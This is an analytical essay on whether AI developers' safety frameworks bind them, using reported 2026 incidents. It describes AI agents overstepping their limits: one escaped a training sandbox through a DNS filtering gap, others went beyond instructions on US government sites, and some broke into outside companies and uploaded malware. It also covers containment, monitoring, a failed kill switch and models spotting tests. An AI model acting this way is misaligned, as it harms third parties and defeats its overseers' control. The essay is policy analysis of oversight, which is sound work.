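Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise applied. If it applied only from 1 September, the August pause went further than the halt clause required. The pause would also fit another part of the framework, which requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. If the promise applied in July, as critics say, a two-week pause in some kinds of training may have fallen short. The text allows either reading because OpenAI decides when a model has reached the threshold, so nobody outside the company can say with confidence whether this was the pause it had promised.

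OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, it still described that update as future work.

### An argument over a table

A dispute over a less severe level in the same framework shows how much a document's layout can affect the way its requirements are read. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of skipping these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which the model hadn't shown.

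The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column of the framework's table that describes the risk. The neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible if the risk column limits the safeguards column, and the critics' reading is possible if it doesn't. A program comparing this framework with another company's would probably find nothing unusual in either column.

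By July, the argument about autonomy was harder to make, because the models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly worked independently for days. OpenAI later disclosed that it hadn't been monitoring every training and test run in which models used tools, and had concentrated on those it considered riskiest.

### A pause the framework didn't require

On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent escaped from a restricted training environment. The agent had a search tool but failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI considered this less serious than earlier incidents but decided not to restart the training run.

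OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed a separate problem that day. Over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. One had posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

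The Preparedness Framework's promise to halt depends on how capable a model is, not on whether it has escaped, so OpenAI took a burdensome step that the promise didn't require. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It added that OpenAI was working on a framework to "codify these practices".

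In this case the practice came before the text. Under decoupling, one would expect an impressive policy with little practice behind it. The September pause fits shared learning or legal caution better, although nearly all the details come from OpenAI. Public pressure may also have contributed, since OpenAI was already facing calls for a slowdown.

### Break-ins at four companies

Anthropic had similar incidents. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real outside systems, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth. In one case, a model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. According to 北京商报, the test environments for the first three cases had been wrongly connected to the internet, and two affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also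 hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar incidents at Meta and Google.

All four companies' frameworks contained all nine of METR's common elements, including capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, but none of those elements covers containing a model during a test. Security for model weights is mainly meant to prevent theft.

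This gap is more serious because companies promise to test their models at full capability. OpenAI's framework, for instance, calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. That is a sensible way to measure danger, but such a model needs an especially secure test environment.

These four companies have some of the most capable models and test them a great deal. A company with a thinner framework might have had a similar incident and never looked for it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the frameworks caused the break-ins, or that companies whose frameworks have fewer elements are safer. But similar documents can all miss the same problem, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

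Anthropic's voluntary policy, whose commitment to delay development depends partly on competitors' progress, didn't clearly require a pause either. The company still moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training, according to Beijing Business Today (北京商报).

Anthropic's disclosures may be better evidence of good faith than the wording of its policy. It told two companies about break-ins they hadn't noticed, even though doing so was embarrassing and it might have faced no consequences for saying nothing.

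### Critics and defenders of the frameworks

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer review frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and argue that the frameworks' common approach is the problem. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, but the three speak only for themselves.

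Their main complaint is that the companies list and guard against the dangers they can foresee but don't estimate the total risk. Organizations in mature industries assume they have missed something. An oil company investigates near misses partly to find hazards nobody had written down, and NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. None of the five frameworks sets out a way to estimate the risk that remains after the safeguards, or the chance that a test fails to detect a dangerous ability.

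Collman and colleagues also point to small omissions that several frameworks share. Google DeepMind, for example, described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm". Collman and colleagues would prefer "models that we assess to pose" such risks, so that readers know the safeguards depend on an assessment, which can miss an ability the model has.

Some of their criticisms look stronger after the events of 2026. They had objected that Anthropic had standards for releasing and securing models but none for training them, and the break-ins happened before any release or independently of one. They had also noticed that Anthropic dropped a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, likewise warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now appearing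 during development and that progress had outpaced several practices for managing them.

Other points are weaker. They reviewed the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI had replaced in April 2025. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better", but complained that it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Asking companies for a probability of catastrophe is reasonable because it forces them to state their assumptions. It would do less to constrain them, because outsiders would have no practical way to show that an estimate of 1% should have been 5%.

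The best evidence for the defenders comes from safeguards against biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with stronger safeguards after tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone make such a weapon. The measures included tighter security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. The three companies' biological thresholds share very little wording, yet they led to much the same action. The White House commitments showed the opposite, since sixteen companies agreed to the same text but had different records of following it.

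These decisions also answer part of the critics' case. The companies added protection because tests were inconclusive, without waiting for proof of danger, which is how Collman and colleagues think companies should handle uncertainty. That approach will matter more if testing keeps getting less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models more often detect when they are being tested, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

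The defence has limits. Bengio and colleagues relied on the developers' own reports of their conduct and don't endorse any particular policy. The differences METR found between the frameworks are a reason not to dismiss them all as copies, but they don't show that any framework is adequate.

### What makes a commitment costly to fake

A promise is better evidence of intent when making it is much harder on someone who doesn't mean it than on someone who does. Vague promises about the climate are weak evidence because any company can make them, and the same is true of many statements in safety frameworks. Four features make a commitment harder to fake, whether or not the company borrowed the wording.

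A numerical target lets people check whether a company met it. In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. By OpenAI's account, it beat that target when the agent escaped in September: the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed, so meeting the target for alerts didn't mean that OpenAI could stop the model. By November, OpenAI had a separate figure for stopping a model, with a central system able to halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Companies can also choose numbers that are too easy to meet.

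Naming a decision-maker takes little effort, but it makes blame for a failure harder to spread around. OpenAI names the advisory group that makes recommendations but leaves the decision to "OpenAI Leadership". The framework would be harder to evade if OpenAI named the person responsible and published each case in which that person overruled the group. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the advisers ever disagree with leadership.

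Outside checks demand more of a company because they give it less control over what people learn. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would use outside evaluators only if it thought a model needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announced a more demanding arrangement. Four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, are to assess its models and safeguards on site, with rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Transluce had already made an uncomfortable claim about the company in September, when it reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. The value of the new arrangement will depend on whether assessors can publish findings that OpenAI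 would prefer to keep private.

The strongest evidence is a sacrifice that a company has already made. Before August 2026, nobody knew whether OpenAI would stop a major training run for safety reasons. It has now done so twice, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. These sacrifices are hard to fake, but they are limited evidence. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services kept running during the September pause, and a company may pause partly to repair its own security or reputation. A pause that let a competitor take the company's customers would be a harder test, and several frameworks have a competitor clause for that situation.

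Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Someone other than the developer could then decide that a model had become too dangerous to keep training, a decision that OpenAI's framework left to OpenAI. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to follow such rules but might also benefit if they held back competitors.
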